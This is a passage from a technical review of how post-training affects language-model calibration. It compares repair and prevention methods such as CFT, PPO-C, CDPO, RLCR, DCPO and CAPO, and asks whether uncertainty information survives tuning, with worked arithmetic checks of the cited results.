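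CFT's advantage over temperature scaling is less secure than the table suggests. A single temperature left the Tulu model with more than half its original error on the exam questions, but in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, a single temperature fitted on exam questions lowered a Tulu 8B model's ECE from 0.178 to 0.022. The two papers used different questions, but the contrast suggests that a better temperature existed for the first Tulu model too. Temperature scaling also beat CFT on the exam questions for all four models when Xiao and colleagues measured calibration error across every option instead of only the top one. For Tulu, this classwise ECE was 0.034 with one temperature and 0.058 with CFT.

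The results also depend on the number of bins used to compute ECE. With ten bins, CFT had the lower top-answer ECE in six of the eight comparisons. With 14 bins, it had the lower ECE in five, and temperature scaling did better in both OLMo comparisons. The ECE of the temperature-scaled OLMo on ARC was 0.116 with ten bins and 0.027 with 14. Binning usually causes a smaller change, so the two sets of results may differ in some other way. The paper reports neither AUROC nor Brier scores, which would show whether CFT helped the models separate right answers from wrong ones or only lowered their confidence.

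There is little sign that fine-tuning on the answer letters of exam questions made the models worse at conversation. GPT-4 compared each model's responses before and after CFT on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. It picked the response from after CFT 52% of the time for Tulu, 46% for Vicuna, 62% for OLMo and 47% for Mistral. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, no model's score changed by more than 0.6 points.

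### Does high accuracy rule out calibration?

Xiao and colleagues also tried to raise accuracy much further. They trained the models to predict the words of each question as well as its answer, and added a penalty for miscalibration. Training repeats these steps:

1. Sort the training questions into bins by the model's confidence in its top answer.
2. Compute the share of correct answers in each bin.
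3. Give each question a target distribution. The top option gets its bin's accuracy, and the other options share the rest in their existing order.
4. Train on the log loss plus λ times the mean squared difference between the model's probabilities and the target.

Suppose the model is right on 70% of the questions in a bin where its average confidence is 0.95. The target for each of those questions is 0.70 for the top option and 0.30 shared among the other three. One weakness is that the bins use the same questions the model is trained on. As it memorizes the answers, its accuracy rises, and so do the targets.

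The argument that a penalty is needed depends on an accuracy threshold. The paper defines a target model as the most accurate one with an ECE of zero. If the target model is 60% accurate, models at or below 60% are in a "calibratable regime", where perfect calibration is possible without losing accuracy. Models above 60% are in a "non-calibratable regime", where some calibration error must remain. The paper also shows that for any accuracy a, there is a model with that accuracy whose probabilities differ from the target model's by at most 2·|0.60 − a|, and that its classwise ECE can't exceed this difference. A model with 50% accuracy therefore need not have a classwise ECE above 0.20.

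Zero ECE is impossible above the threshold by definition, since a more accurate model with zero ECE would itself be the target. But the threshold may not exclude any model, because the theory assumes that a model can assign any probabilities. If a model is right 90% of the time, we can group its answers by the letter it chose and replace its probabilities in each group with the frequencies at which A, B, C and D were actually right. ECE is then zero, and accuracy is still 90% as long as the chosen letter is the one most often right in its group. The target model could therefore be as accurate as the best model available. Any real limit has to come from what training can reach, and Xiao and colleagues leave the location of the threshold open.

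The paper's own results give little support for the penalty. The table compares results on the exam questions after training without the penalty and with it at the chosen weight, λ = 1.

| Model | Accuracy, λ = 0 | Accuracy, λ = 1 | ECE, λ = 0 | ECE, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 89.6% | 83.4% | 0.088 | 0.090 |
| Vicuna 7B | 83.2% | 60.2% | 0.122 | 0.047 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 88.5% | 85.1% | 0.100 | 0.099 |
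| Mistral 7B | 90.9% | 83.0% | 0.098 | 0.098 |

For three of the models, the penalty lowered accuracy by three to eight points and left ECE almost unchanged. It improved Vicuna's calibration but lowered its accuracy by 23 points. At λ = 1.8, Tulu's ECE fell to 0.018 and its accuracy to 43.7%. With the penalty alone, ECE was close to zero, but accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing.

Vicuna's accuracy on the exam questions rose surprisingly far, from 43% to 83%, after training on 3,000 of them without the penalty. With the penalty it reached 60%, and on ARC it gained only eight points. Overlap between the training and test questions would explain the 40-point gain and would also make these results a poor guide to how accuracy limits calibration.

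### Supervised training after reinforcement learning

SFT can also restore calibration in a model whose training ended with reinforcement learning, as it did for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The training data Xie and colleagues used helps explain how.

Fine-tuning on ordinary SFT data can lower a model's accuracy. Training Qwen on the solutions that come with GSM8K reduced its accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, because the reasoning in those solutions differs in style from the model's own. Accuracy rose to 94.6% with *self-distillation*, in which the model writes several solutions and trains on the first one that reaches the right answer.

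They also trained the model on the confidence question itself. Each example contained a right or wrong answer that the model had written, a question asking whether the answer was correct, and the true "Yes" or "No". Log loss on these examples is lowest when the model's probability of "Yes" matches how often such answers are right.

The effect is clearest on TriviaQA. When Xie and colleagues sorted the original model's answers into ten equal groups by confidence, the top six groups all had an average confidence of 1.000, although their accuracy ranged from 45% to 94%. After SFT, the top six groups had average confidences from 0.46 to 0.94 and accuracies from 44% to 98%. AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.908. With only two options, a single temperature could not have produced this increase, so training must have done more than rescale the model's confidence, either by recovering old information or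 by adding new information.

A practical test used the model's confidence to decide when it should look up documents before answering. The original model's confidence gave little control over lookups, since raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased the share of questions with a lookup from 25% to 31%. After SFT, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the model after SFT looked up documents for 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from always looking them up. SFT did less to improve the choice of which questions to look up. At lookup rates of about 20%, lookups raised accuracy by 8.3 points after SFT and by 7.9 points before it.

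The paper's comparison of SFT with GRPO and DPO favors SFT in two ways. GRPO gave the model a reward of 1 for a correct "Yes" or "No" and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages certainty. For TriviaQA and GSM8K, the rejected response in each DPO pair was an empty string, so these pairs taught the model to prefer answering to not answering, rather than right answers to wrong ones. The experiment also doesn't show whether the restored calibration would carry over to other tasks, because the model was trained on examples from the same seven tasks used to test it.

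### Correcting the reward in RLHF

A developer who controls the RLHF stage can try to prevent the loss of calibration. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* finds that reward models favor high stated confidence and proposes two ways to remove this bias, neither of which requires questions with known answers.

The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. Each preference pair has a better response b and a worse one w. The method makes two copies of each, one with a random high confidence score (7 to 10) and one with a random low score (0 to 3). With R for the reward and σ for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the loss is

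−log σ(R(b, high) − R(b, low)) − log σ(R(w, low) − R(w, high))

It is low when the reward model prefers high confidence on the better response and low confidence on the worse one.

The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. It removes the confidence statement from a response, gets a reward r for the rest, and compares r with a running average of recent rewards, m. If the model stated a confidence of s, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the adjusted reward is

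r + 2·(r − m)·(s − 0.5)

If m is 1.0, a response with r = 1.5 ends up with 1.9 when its stated confidence is 0.9, and with 1.2 when it is 0.2. A response with r = 0.5 ends up with 0.1 when its stated confidence is 0.9, and with 0.8 when it is 0.2.

PPO-M and PPO-C both lowered the ECE of stated confidence, but much error remained. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning first, Llama 3 8B's ECE, averaged over the paper's six question sets, was 0.41 with ordinary PPO, 0.37 with PPO-M and 0.33 with PPO-C. Mistral 7B's was 0.40 with ordinary PPO, 0.33 with PPO-M and 0.35 with PPO-C. Average accuracy stayed within about a point of ordinary PPO's, and scores on the chat benchmarks MT-Bench and Arena-Hard were similar.

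The models' stated confidence fell without becoming much more informative. Llama's average AUROC was 0.55 with ordinary PPO, 0.56 with PPO-M and 0.54 with PPO-C. Mistral with PPO-M is an extreme case. Its ECE on SciQ was only 0.011, but its AUROC was 0.51, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

The reward formulas help explain this. In PPO-C, the adjusted reward is linear in the stated confidence, s, so a model does best by stating full confidence if it expects its response to beat the average, and no confidence otherwise. Reporting 0.6 is never the best choice, even when the chance of a good response is 60%. PPO-M has a similar gap because its training data contains no confidence scores between 3 and 7. Both methods also depend on the reward model's quality ratings, which can differ from whether an answer is correct.

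*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* extends the PPO-M idea to DPO by adding the same two confidence comparisons to the DPO loss. It uses this version, CDPO, to repair a Mistral 7B model that had already been through DPO. Averages over the six sets, again without written reasoning, were:

| Further training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary DPO on the same data | 0.32 | 0.54 |
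| CDPO | 0.26 | 0.61 |

More than half of the improvement in ECE came from the extra preference data alone. But only CDPO improved AUROC, which suggests that the confidence comparisons taught the model something about which of its answers were likely to be correct.

### Paying for an accurate probability

RLVR has an advantage over RLHF here because the reward comes from a check of the answer. In 2025 Damani and colleagues proposed RLCR, which adds a Brier penalty on stated confidence to the usual reward for a right answer. In its simplest form, a response that states confidence q receives

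y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p. The best report is therefore the true probability.

Substituting this into the expected reward gives p² − (q − p)², which equals p² when the model reports honestly (q = p). This rises with p, so the model still maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In principle, the Brier term need not reduce accuracy.

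Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and found that calibration improved greatly but accuracy fell somewhat. They compared RLCR with ordinary GRPO and with their own method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO). The results are averages over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stated | 46.4% | 0.435 |
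| GRPO | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8% | 0.128 |

RLCR also raised the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.753, from 0.532 with GRPO. Its accuracy was 3.9 points lower than GRPO's when GRPO had an ordinary prompt, but only 0.9 points lower when GRPO's prompt also asked for a confidence. Asking for a number seems to have distracted the GRPO model, which had not trained on such prompts. Most of the loss in accuracy came on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has only 30 problems a year. On the 2024 problems, when both models had to state a confidence, RLCR scored 32.8% and GRPO 40.0%, a difference of about two problems.

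Results from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, are stronger evidence that improving calibration can reduce accuracy. Average accuracy over the same five sets was 64.3% with GRPO, 59.8% with RLCR and 64.5% with DCPO. The ECEs were 0.217, 0.140 and 0.135, respectively.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that the conflict between accuracy and calibration is built into the training objective. Suppose a model is overconfident, so its average confidence is higher than its accuracy. Better calibration then requires lower average confidence. But if right responses usually carry higher confidence than wrong ones, training that makes right responses more common will raise average confidence. Ma and colleagues formalize this by comparing the update that improves accuracy with the one that improves calibration. They find that the two updates point in opposing directions whenever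 confidence and correctness are positively correlated.

This proof holds accuracy fixed when calculating the effect on calibration, but making right responses more common raises accuracy as well as overall confidence. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.9 when right and 0.8 when wrong. Its overall confidence is 0.86, which exceeds its accuracy by 0.26. If accuracy rises to 70% and those two averages stay the same, overall confidence rises to 0.87 and the gap shrinks to 0.17.

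The same correction applies in general. Let R be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the response's confidence. With (c − a)² as the calibration loss, the paper's measure of agreement between the two updates becomes

2(c − a)·(Var(R) − Cov(R, φ))

Var(R) equals a(1 − a). The covariance equals a(1 − a) times the difference in average confidence between right and wrong responses. That difference can't exceed 1, so the result is never negative for an overconfident model, and the argument for a built-in conflict fails.

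A more likely cause is the way GRPO assigns credit. Suppose all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong. Ordinary GRPO gives them equal rewards, so none becomes more likely. With a Brier term, seven responses that state 0.9 confidence receive −0.81, while one that states 0.3 receives −0.09. That last response has an advantage of 0.63, so the update makes all its tokens more likely, including its faulty reasoning, when the model should have learned only to state lower confidence.

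### Separating the answer from the confidence

DCPO removes this interference. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. DCPO computes a separate reward and advantage for each part. The reward for the reasoning and answer depends only on whether the answer was right, and the reward for the confidence depends only on how accurate the stated confidence was.

The confidence reward is the negative distance between the model's stated confidence and a target. The target is halfway between the correctness of the response (1 or 0) and the share of correct responses in its group of samples. If five of eight responses are correct, the target is 0.81 for a correct response and 0.31 for an incorrect one. Including the group's share makes the target steadier than a single result would be, and including the individual result lets the model learn to separate correct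 from incorrect answers to the same question.

Both parts of the target helped. Using only the group's share raised ECE from 0.128 to 0.209, while using only individual results gave an ECE of 0.138 but lowered accuracy by two points.

The paper's proof that DCPO leads to the right confidence doesn't apply to the reward DCPO uses. The proof requires a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, but DCPO uses absolute distance. If the target is 0.81 for a right response and 0.31 for a wrong one, and a response has a 60% chance of being right, reporting 0.81 minimizes the expected distance. The same report would be best if the chance were 90%. The good results are evidence that DCPO works on these tasks, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

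The choice of reward seems to matter as well as decoupling. When Ma and colleagues removed decoupling from DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. RLCR, which also has no decoupling, had an ECE of 0.139. Its Brier reward seems to preserve calibration much better than DCPO's reward when a single advantage covers the whole response.

One variant added calibration only after the main training, apparently by training the finished GRPO model for 80 more steps with a reward based solely on the Brier score. Its accuracy (56.3%) and ECE (0.223) were both worse than when the model learned calibration alongside the main task. By contrast, the SFT repair of Qwen3-4B raised average accuracy.

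Any reward for stated confidence is further limited because reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs the model already produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* found that fewer than 5% of the confidences stated by three reasoning models were below 0.5. If such values were spread evenly over questions, about two-thirds of groups of eight responses would contain none. In those groups, the Brier term can favor 0.8 over 0.95 but can't teach the model to say 0.2. This may partly explain why Ma and colleagues found that RLCR's stated values clustered near the extremes of the scale, although the best values under a Brier reward are graded.

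### Rewarding the right order

Wang and colleagues propose calibration-aware policy optimization (CAPO) to prevent the loss of ranking that they observed under GRPO. CAPO trains the model to give right responses a higher average log-probability per token than wrong responses to the same question, without asking it to state a number.

CAPO compares every right response in a group with every wrong one. If their average log-probabilities are l_right and l_wrong, the pair gets the weight

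1 / (1 + exp((l_right − l_wrong)/τ))

where τ controls how sharply the weight changes. A right response's advantage is the sum of its weights, and a wrong response's advantage is minus the sum of its own. With τ = 0.5, a right response that trails a wrong one by 1 gets a weight of 0.88 from that pair, while one that leads by 3 gets only 0.002. Training therefore concentrates on pairs in the wrong order. GRPO gives every right response in the group the same advantage.

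This emphasis can amplify bad examples. A right answer that looks very unlikely may be a lucky guess, and a wrong answer that looks very likely may contain only a small slip. CAPO filters out both by ignoring right responses with a *perplexity* above 2.5 and wrong responses with a perplexity below 1.05, as measured by the model from before reinforcement learning. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability. Without the filter, accuracy stopped improving or fell. Adding the filter to GRPO did not improve GRPO's ranking, so the pairwise weights are essential.

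On AIME 2025, the share of correctly ordered pairs was 0.63 with GRPO and 0.78 with CAPO for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and 0.54 and 0.79 for the 7B version. CAPO's accuracy matched or exceeded GRPO's. When Wang and colleagues used confidence to help choose among several sampled answers, the 7B model got 38.3% of the 2024 and 2025 problems right with CAPO and 33.3% with GRPO, a difference of three problems out of 60.

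The ranking measure compares responses to the same question, but a user who asks many different questions needs to know which answers to check. A model could rank its attempts at each problem perfectly and still be equally confident on easy and hard problems. An abstention test partly addresses this. In the test, models declined to answer when their confidence fell below a threshold, and CAPO's remaining answers were more accurate than GRPO's when both answered the same share of questions. However, CAPO's scores are not probabilities, and converting them to calibrated probabilities would take a separate step using questions with known answers.

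### Transfer and cost

The experiments differ in what they trained, what it cost and how far they tested it.

| Method | Aim | Confidence | Accuracy | Test furthest from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFT | Repair | Letter probabilities | Up 1 to 4 points | School science, same format |
| SFT after RL | Repair | Label or "Yes" probability | Up 4 points on average | None beyond the seven training tasks |
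| CDPO | Repair | Stated | About the same | Six question sets |
| PPO-M, PPO-C | Prevention | Stated | About the same as PPO | Six question sets |
| CAPO | Prevention | Token probabilities | Same as GRPO or higher | Other mathematics sets |
| RLCR | Separate skill | Stated | 1 to 4 points below GRPO | Other mathematics sets |
| DCPO | Separate skill | Stated | About the same as GRPO | Other mathematics sets |

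The accuracy entries for RLCR and DCPO are for Qwen3-8B on mathematics.

PPO-M, PPO-C and CDPO had the broadest test of transfer, because their training used general preference data and no labelled questions from a target task. They also left some of the largest errors. The methods with the lowest ECEs were tested on data that most closely matched their training data. Ma and colleagues also applied RLCR and DCPO to programming, where DCPO again kept GRPO's accuracy and RLCR lost some. But they trained separate models on programming problems, so their results don't show whether a model that learns to state its confidence in mathematics can do so in programming.

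Even within mathematics, the learned confidence didn't fully adjust to difficulty. After DCPO, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 36.5% of the MATH-500 problems, with an ECE of 0.203, and 3.3% of the AIME 2025 problems, with an ECE of 0.335. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 57% on MATH-500 and 37% on AIME 2025, a drop of 20 points, while its accuracy dropped by 33.

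## Does information about uncertainty survive post-training?

Much of the information about uncertainty survives post-training, though probably not all. When tuned models write short factual answers, their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as their base models' probabilities do. On multiple-choice exams, the probabilities of the answer letters seem to separate them less well after tuning, but the models' hidden states retain part of the lost information.

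A low ECE after a repair doesn't show that information about uncertainty survived post-training, because a model can achieve it by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Training can push a model towards this. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve the stated confidence of an agent, a model that carries out tasks in steps. The agent's average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, depending on the reward, while only 5.7% of its steps succeeded. Much of the improvement in ECE therefore came from learning how rarely steps succeed. AUROC early in each task also rose by 0.05 to 0.10, so the agent got somewhat better at telling good steps from bad ones.

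ECE can also improve while AUROC gets worse. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, Wang and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning for stated confidence improved ECE and the Brier score but worsened AUROC.

### A check against constant confidence

Even when a paper reports no AUROC, its Brier score can help show whether a model's confidence carries information about correctness. A model that is right on a share a of the questions and always gives confidence a has zero reliability and resolution, so its Brier score is a(1 − a), the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition. If a model scores lower than this, its confidence must vary with correctness, but a model that scores higher may still have useful information on the wrong scale. For example, before its training, the agent had a Brier score of 0.229 early in each task, compared with 0.161 for a constant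 confidence. Yet it succeeded on 56% of the quarter of tasks where it was most confident, compared with 20% of all tasks.

The decomposition also shows how much information a failed check can hide. Rearranged, it gives resolution as a(1 − a) − Brier + reliability. Reliability is an average of squared gaps, which can't be smaller than the square of the average gap, so

resolution ≥ a(1 − a) − Brier + ECE²

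The table shows both tests applied to the results in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, whose method (ATS) sets a separate temperature for each token.

| Model | Test | Constant | Brier after ATS | Resolution, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | MMLU | 0.249 | 0.227 | 0.038 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.242 | 0.217 | 0.029 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.218 | 0.264 | 0 |
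| Llama 2 13B Chat | MMLU | 0.249 | 0.211 | 0.046 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.218 | 0.200 | 0.022 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.233 | 0.267 | 0.002 |
| Qwen 7B Chat | MMLU | 0.245 | 0.190 | 0.057 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.250 | 0.303 | 0.011 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.177 | 0.188 | 0.016 |

The check is valid only if the Brier score compares confidence in the chosen answer with whether that answer was right. For MMLU, the paper mentions "confidences and correctness labels" but gives no formula. Its published score of 0.313 for the uncorrected Llama 2 7B Chat fits this reading. The model's accuracy was 0.47, and if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.77. A constant confidence of 0.77 would score 0.34 on chosen answers, while scoring all four options would give about 0.20 as an average or 0.80 as a sum. On the two free-text sets, each answer has only one confidence, so the score isn't ambiguous.

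All three models pass on MMLU and fail on TruthfulQA. On TriviaQA, both Llama models pass and Qwen fails. ATS cut Llama 2 7B Chat's ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.507 to 0.197, but the result is still worse than a constant confidence, and the inequality doesn't guarantee that any information remains. Qwen's confidence must still carry some information even on the two sets where it fails. However, resolution ignores direction, so it would also count confidence that tends to be higher on wrong answers.

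ATS may have discarded information. For Llama 2 13B Chat on TriviaQA, a single temperature and ATS gave nearly equal ECEs (0.065 and 0.061), but ATS had a worse Brier score (0.200 versus 0.185). This is most likely because its separate temperatures disturbed the ranking of answers by confidence.

### Chat models still rank their answers

The broadest evidence that this information survives comes from Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh's *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024). They tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, using the probability of the chosen letter as confidence. Most models were clearly overconfident. Average AUROC for predicting correctness from confidence ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, and it rose with model accuracy (correlation 0.83). Calibration error had no clear relation to accuracy. They conclude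 that fine-tuning distorts a model's information about uncertainty without erasing it.

The models could also abstain when their confidence fell below a threshold chosen using only 20 labelled questions. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's score per 100 questions rose from 1.7 to 27.0. Twenty labels are too few to teach a model which questions it gets wrong, so the information must already have been in its probabilities.

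The study included no base models, so it can't show how much information post-training removed. Four of the chat models had accuracies between 67% and 69%, but their AUROCs were 0.60, 0.62, 0.68 and 0.76. Post-training may have harmed some of them more than others, or their base models may have differed from the start.

A low AUROC can also result from how a researcher reads the probabilities. Xie and colleagues tested the tuned Gemma 3 4B on seven tasks. The raw probability of the model's answer or of "Yes" had an average AUROC of 0.54, little better than chance. Dividing by the total probability of all the permitted answers raised the average to 0.75. Plaut and colleagues didn't make this adjustment, so some of their lower values may understate how much information about uncertainty the models retained.

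### Six base models and their tuned versions

Tian and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons, between the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B. They report that RLHF generally worsened both ECE and AUC, the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered. The fall in AUC doesn't prove that the model got worse at ranking its answers by confidence, because a less accurate model can have a lower AUC even if its ranking is equally good. For example, a model that ranks its answers at random has the same accuracy whatever share it answers, so its AUC equals its accuracy.

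The constant-confidence check can be applied more broadly, to the six pairs of models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested on MMLU. Their paper describes scoring all four options, but its Brier scores must be for the top answer alone. The tuned Gemma 3 4B scored 0.381 at 57% accuracy, and an average over all four options couldn't exceed 0.32 at that accuracy. The table uses the plain prompt for both models in each pair.

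| Model | Base: constant | Base: Brier | Base: resolution, at least | Tuned: constant | Tuned: Brier | Tuned: resolution, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.234 | 0.171 | 0.067 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 0.040 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.192 | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.168 | 0.141 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.219 | 0.171 | 0.050 | 0.211 | 0.239 | 0.029 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.151 | 0.114 | 0.039 | 0.147 | 0.128 | 0.032 |
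| Gemma 3 4B | 0.250 | 0.197 | 0.057 | 0.245 | 0.381 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.197 | 0.142 | 0.066 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.014 |

Every base model beats its constant, but only three of the six tuned models do. The guaranteed resolution falls in every pair, from an average of 0.059 to 0.026. These are minimums, so a tuned model could have kept more if its errors vary widely between confidence levels. But for the tuned Llama 3.1 70B to match its base model's minimum of 0.072, its root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy would have to be 0.21, and its average gap is only 0.08. Tuning therefore probably reduced resolution, at least in that model's letter probabilities.

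The tuned models also gave different answers, which can lower separation without any loss of information. Suppose a base model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, all with high confidence. Of its 40 errors, 20 have low confidence and 20 have high confidence, so its AUROC is 0.75. If tuning teaches the model the answers to the 20 low-confidence questions and it becomes highly confident in them, its accuracy rises to 80%. Its AUROC falls to 0.5, however, because the 20 remaining errors have the same high confidence as the correct answers.

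### Comparing confidence in the same answers

Having both models rate the same answers avoids this problem. Tan and colleagues did this in their BaseCal experiments, where the base model scored answers that the tuned model had written. They designed the experiments to improve calibration, but the results can also be used to test separation.

The table shows the Brier score minus ECE², averaged over Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B. ECE² is the least that remaining miscalibration can contribute to the Brier score. Lower values in the table mean better separation of correct from incorrect answers. The first column shows results from rescaling the tuned model's own probabilities with one temperature, fitted with labels on the free-text sets and with DACA on MMLU. The second shows results from BaseCal-Proj, which maps the tuned model's hidden states linearly onto the base model's.

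| Questions | Tuned, one T | Tuned, linear map | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.180 | 0.184 | 0.177 |
| Natural Questions | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| WebQuestions | 0.226 | 0.232 | 0.234 |
| SQuAD | 0.179 | 0.184 | 0.186 |
| MMLU | 0.174 | 0.160 | 0.153 |

On the free-text sets, the tuned models' own probabilities did about as well as the base models'. The evidence is strongest for TriviaQA, where little miscalibration remained in either column of the table. On the other three sets, the base models' scores still had large calibration errors. If those errors were uneven, the base models separate right answers from wrong ones better than the table suggests.

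On MMLU, however, the base model did better than the rescaled tuned model in all three families. Part of its advantage may come from using a second model, since disagreement between two models is a sign of error whichever one has more information. But the linear map closed about two-thirds of the gap using the tuned model's hidden states, which suggests that much of the missing information was still in the tuned model.

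### Evidence from hidden states

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for a difference between true and false statements in the hidden states of base and tuned models. They used simple statements, such as ones about which country a city is in. To find a direction that points towards truth, they subtracted the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones. They then tested each direction on a kind of statement they hadn't used to find it.

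A direction from the base Llama 3.1 8B classified the tuned model's hidden states correctly 93.2% of the time on average across six sets of statements, compared with 92.7% for the tuned model's own direction. Adding the base direction to the tuned model's hidden state could also switch its output between "TRUE" and "FALSE".

Du and colleagues also examined *entropy neurons*, which scale all the logits together, much as a temperature does. The base and tuned models had largely the same ones, so these neurons don't explain the difference in confidence. The results show that an internal distinction between true and false survives post-training. But it is easier for a model to recognize a false statement about a well-known city than to recognize which of its own answers to hard questions are wrong.

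*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for reasoning models trained with only SFT or only reinforcement learning. Its evidence comes from a classifier trained to predict, from the hidden state at the end of each TriviaQA question, whether the model would answer correctly. The classifier's reported accuracy was 53.9% for the base model but 15.5% for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, and the paper concludes that post-training destroyed the information about uncertainty.

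That number can't support the inference. MiMo answered only 15.5% of the questions correctly, so a classifier that always predicted a wrong answer would be right 84.5% of the time. Nine of the ten classifier accuracies in the paper are also the same as the models' own TriviaQA accuracies, so the table probably lists the wrong quantity.

### Before and after reasoning

For models that reason at length, the available information about uncertainty depends on when researchers measure confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems. They trained one on a stronger model's correct solutions (SFT) and another using GRPO with a reward for correct answers. For the third they used *on-policy distillation*, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the stronger model's token probabilities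 on them.

They measured confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were. They used the confidence just before the reasoning began to predict whether the model's most common sampled answer would be right. After the reasoning, they kept only the 10% of solutions with the highest average confidence and took a majority vote among those.

| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions | Accuracy, most confident 10% |
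|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

An AUROC of 0.320 still reflects information about uncertainty, which is absent only at 0.5. A user who knew to reverse the scores would get an AUROC of 0.680, higher than the starting model's. The GRPO model's AUROC was below 0.5 on all four test sets, so a system that skipped problems when the model's confidence was low would tend to skip the ones it got right.

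After the reasoning, the GRPO model's confidence was the most useful of the four. This seems to conflict with the CAPO experiments, in which GRPO made confidence steadily worse at ranking right responses to a question above wrong ones. Those experiments used other starting models and measured confidence differently, by the log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. Li and colleagues also began with a model that had already been post-trained, so their results can't show what information the base model contained.

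### What each repair can prove

A successful repair is evidence of survival only to the extent that the information came from the tuned model.

| Source of confidence | What it adds from outside | What good separation shows |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples | Nothing | The outputs contain the information |
| One shared temperature | One number | The outputs contain it, on a distorted scale |
| Linear map to base hidden states | About 17 million weights, but no answers | The hidden states probably contain it |
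| Fine-tuning on labelled answers | Thousands of answers | The model may have learned it afresh |
| Scores from the base model | A whole second model | Nothing about the tuned model |

The clearest evidence comes from rescaling a model's confidence with one temperature shared across all answers, because a single number can't add information about which answers are wrong. After DACA set the temperature, Tulu 3's Brier score hardly changed from one training stage to the next. DPO therefore did little to reduce the separation between the model's confidence in right and wrong answers, unless a change in accuracy offset the effect.

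Fine-tuning gives the highest AUROCs but the weakest evidence that information about uncertainty survives post-training. SFT raised the average AUROC of Qwen3-4B-Instruct to 0.879, but Xie and colleagues didn't test the base model, so it's unknown how that value compares with the AUROC before post-training. A model can also learn from the training labels which topics it usually fails on, which raises its AUROC on similar questions without recovering any information it had before post-training.

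### What the base model may never have had

A poor result after repair shows that post-training lost information only if the base model did better. The misconceptions behind TruthfulQA's questions also appear in the text that base models learn from, so a base model may be confident in the same wrong answers. In that case, there would be no information about uncertainty for a repair to restore, which would explain why ATS failed the constant-confidence check on TruthfulQA. But the chat models that Plaut and colleagues tested had an average AUROC of 0.67 on the multiple-choice version, so some information was available when the models were given the options.

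Even good methods leave many errors undetected. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that AUROC for realistic factual questions mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85, across models and methods. An AUROC of 0.80 in a tuned model is therefore not enough, by itself, to show that tuning damaged the model's information about uncertainty.

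Base models may have several separate signals of uncertainty rather than one general one. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) found several directions in the hidden states of pretrained models that predict better than chance whether an answer is correct, but no single direction shared by all kinds of question. Post-training could therefore damage one signal and leave another intact, and a classifier fitted on one dataset could miss a signal that matters on another.

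Long reasoning is the extreme case, because base models tended to give wrong answers higher confidence than right ones in tests by Zollo and colleagues. Base models' token probabilities therefore can't serve as an upper limit for long reasoning.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The three explanations are survival, partial loss, and information that was never there. They make different predictions, and an experiment could test them on a model family with public checkpoints from every stage, such as OLMo 2:

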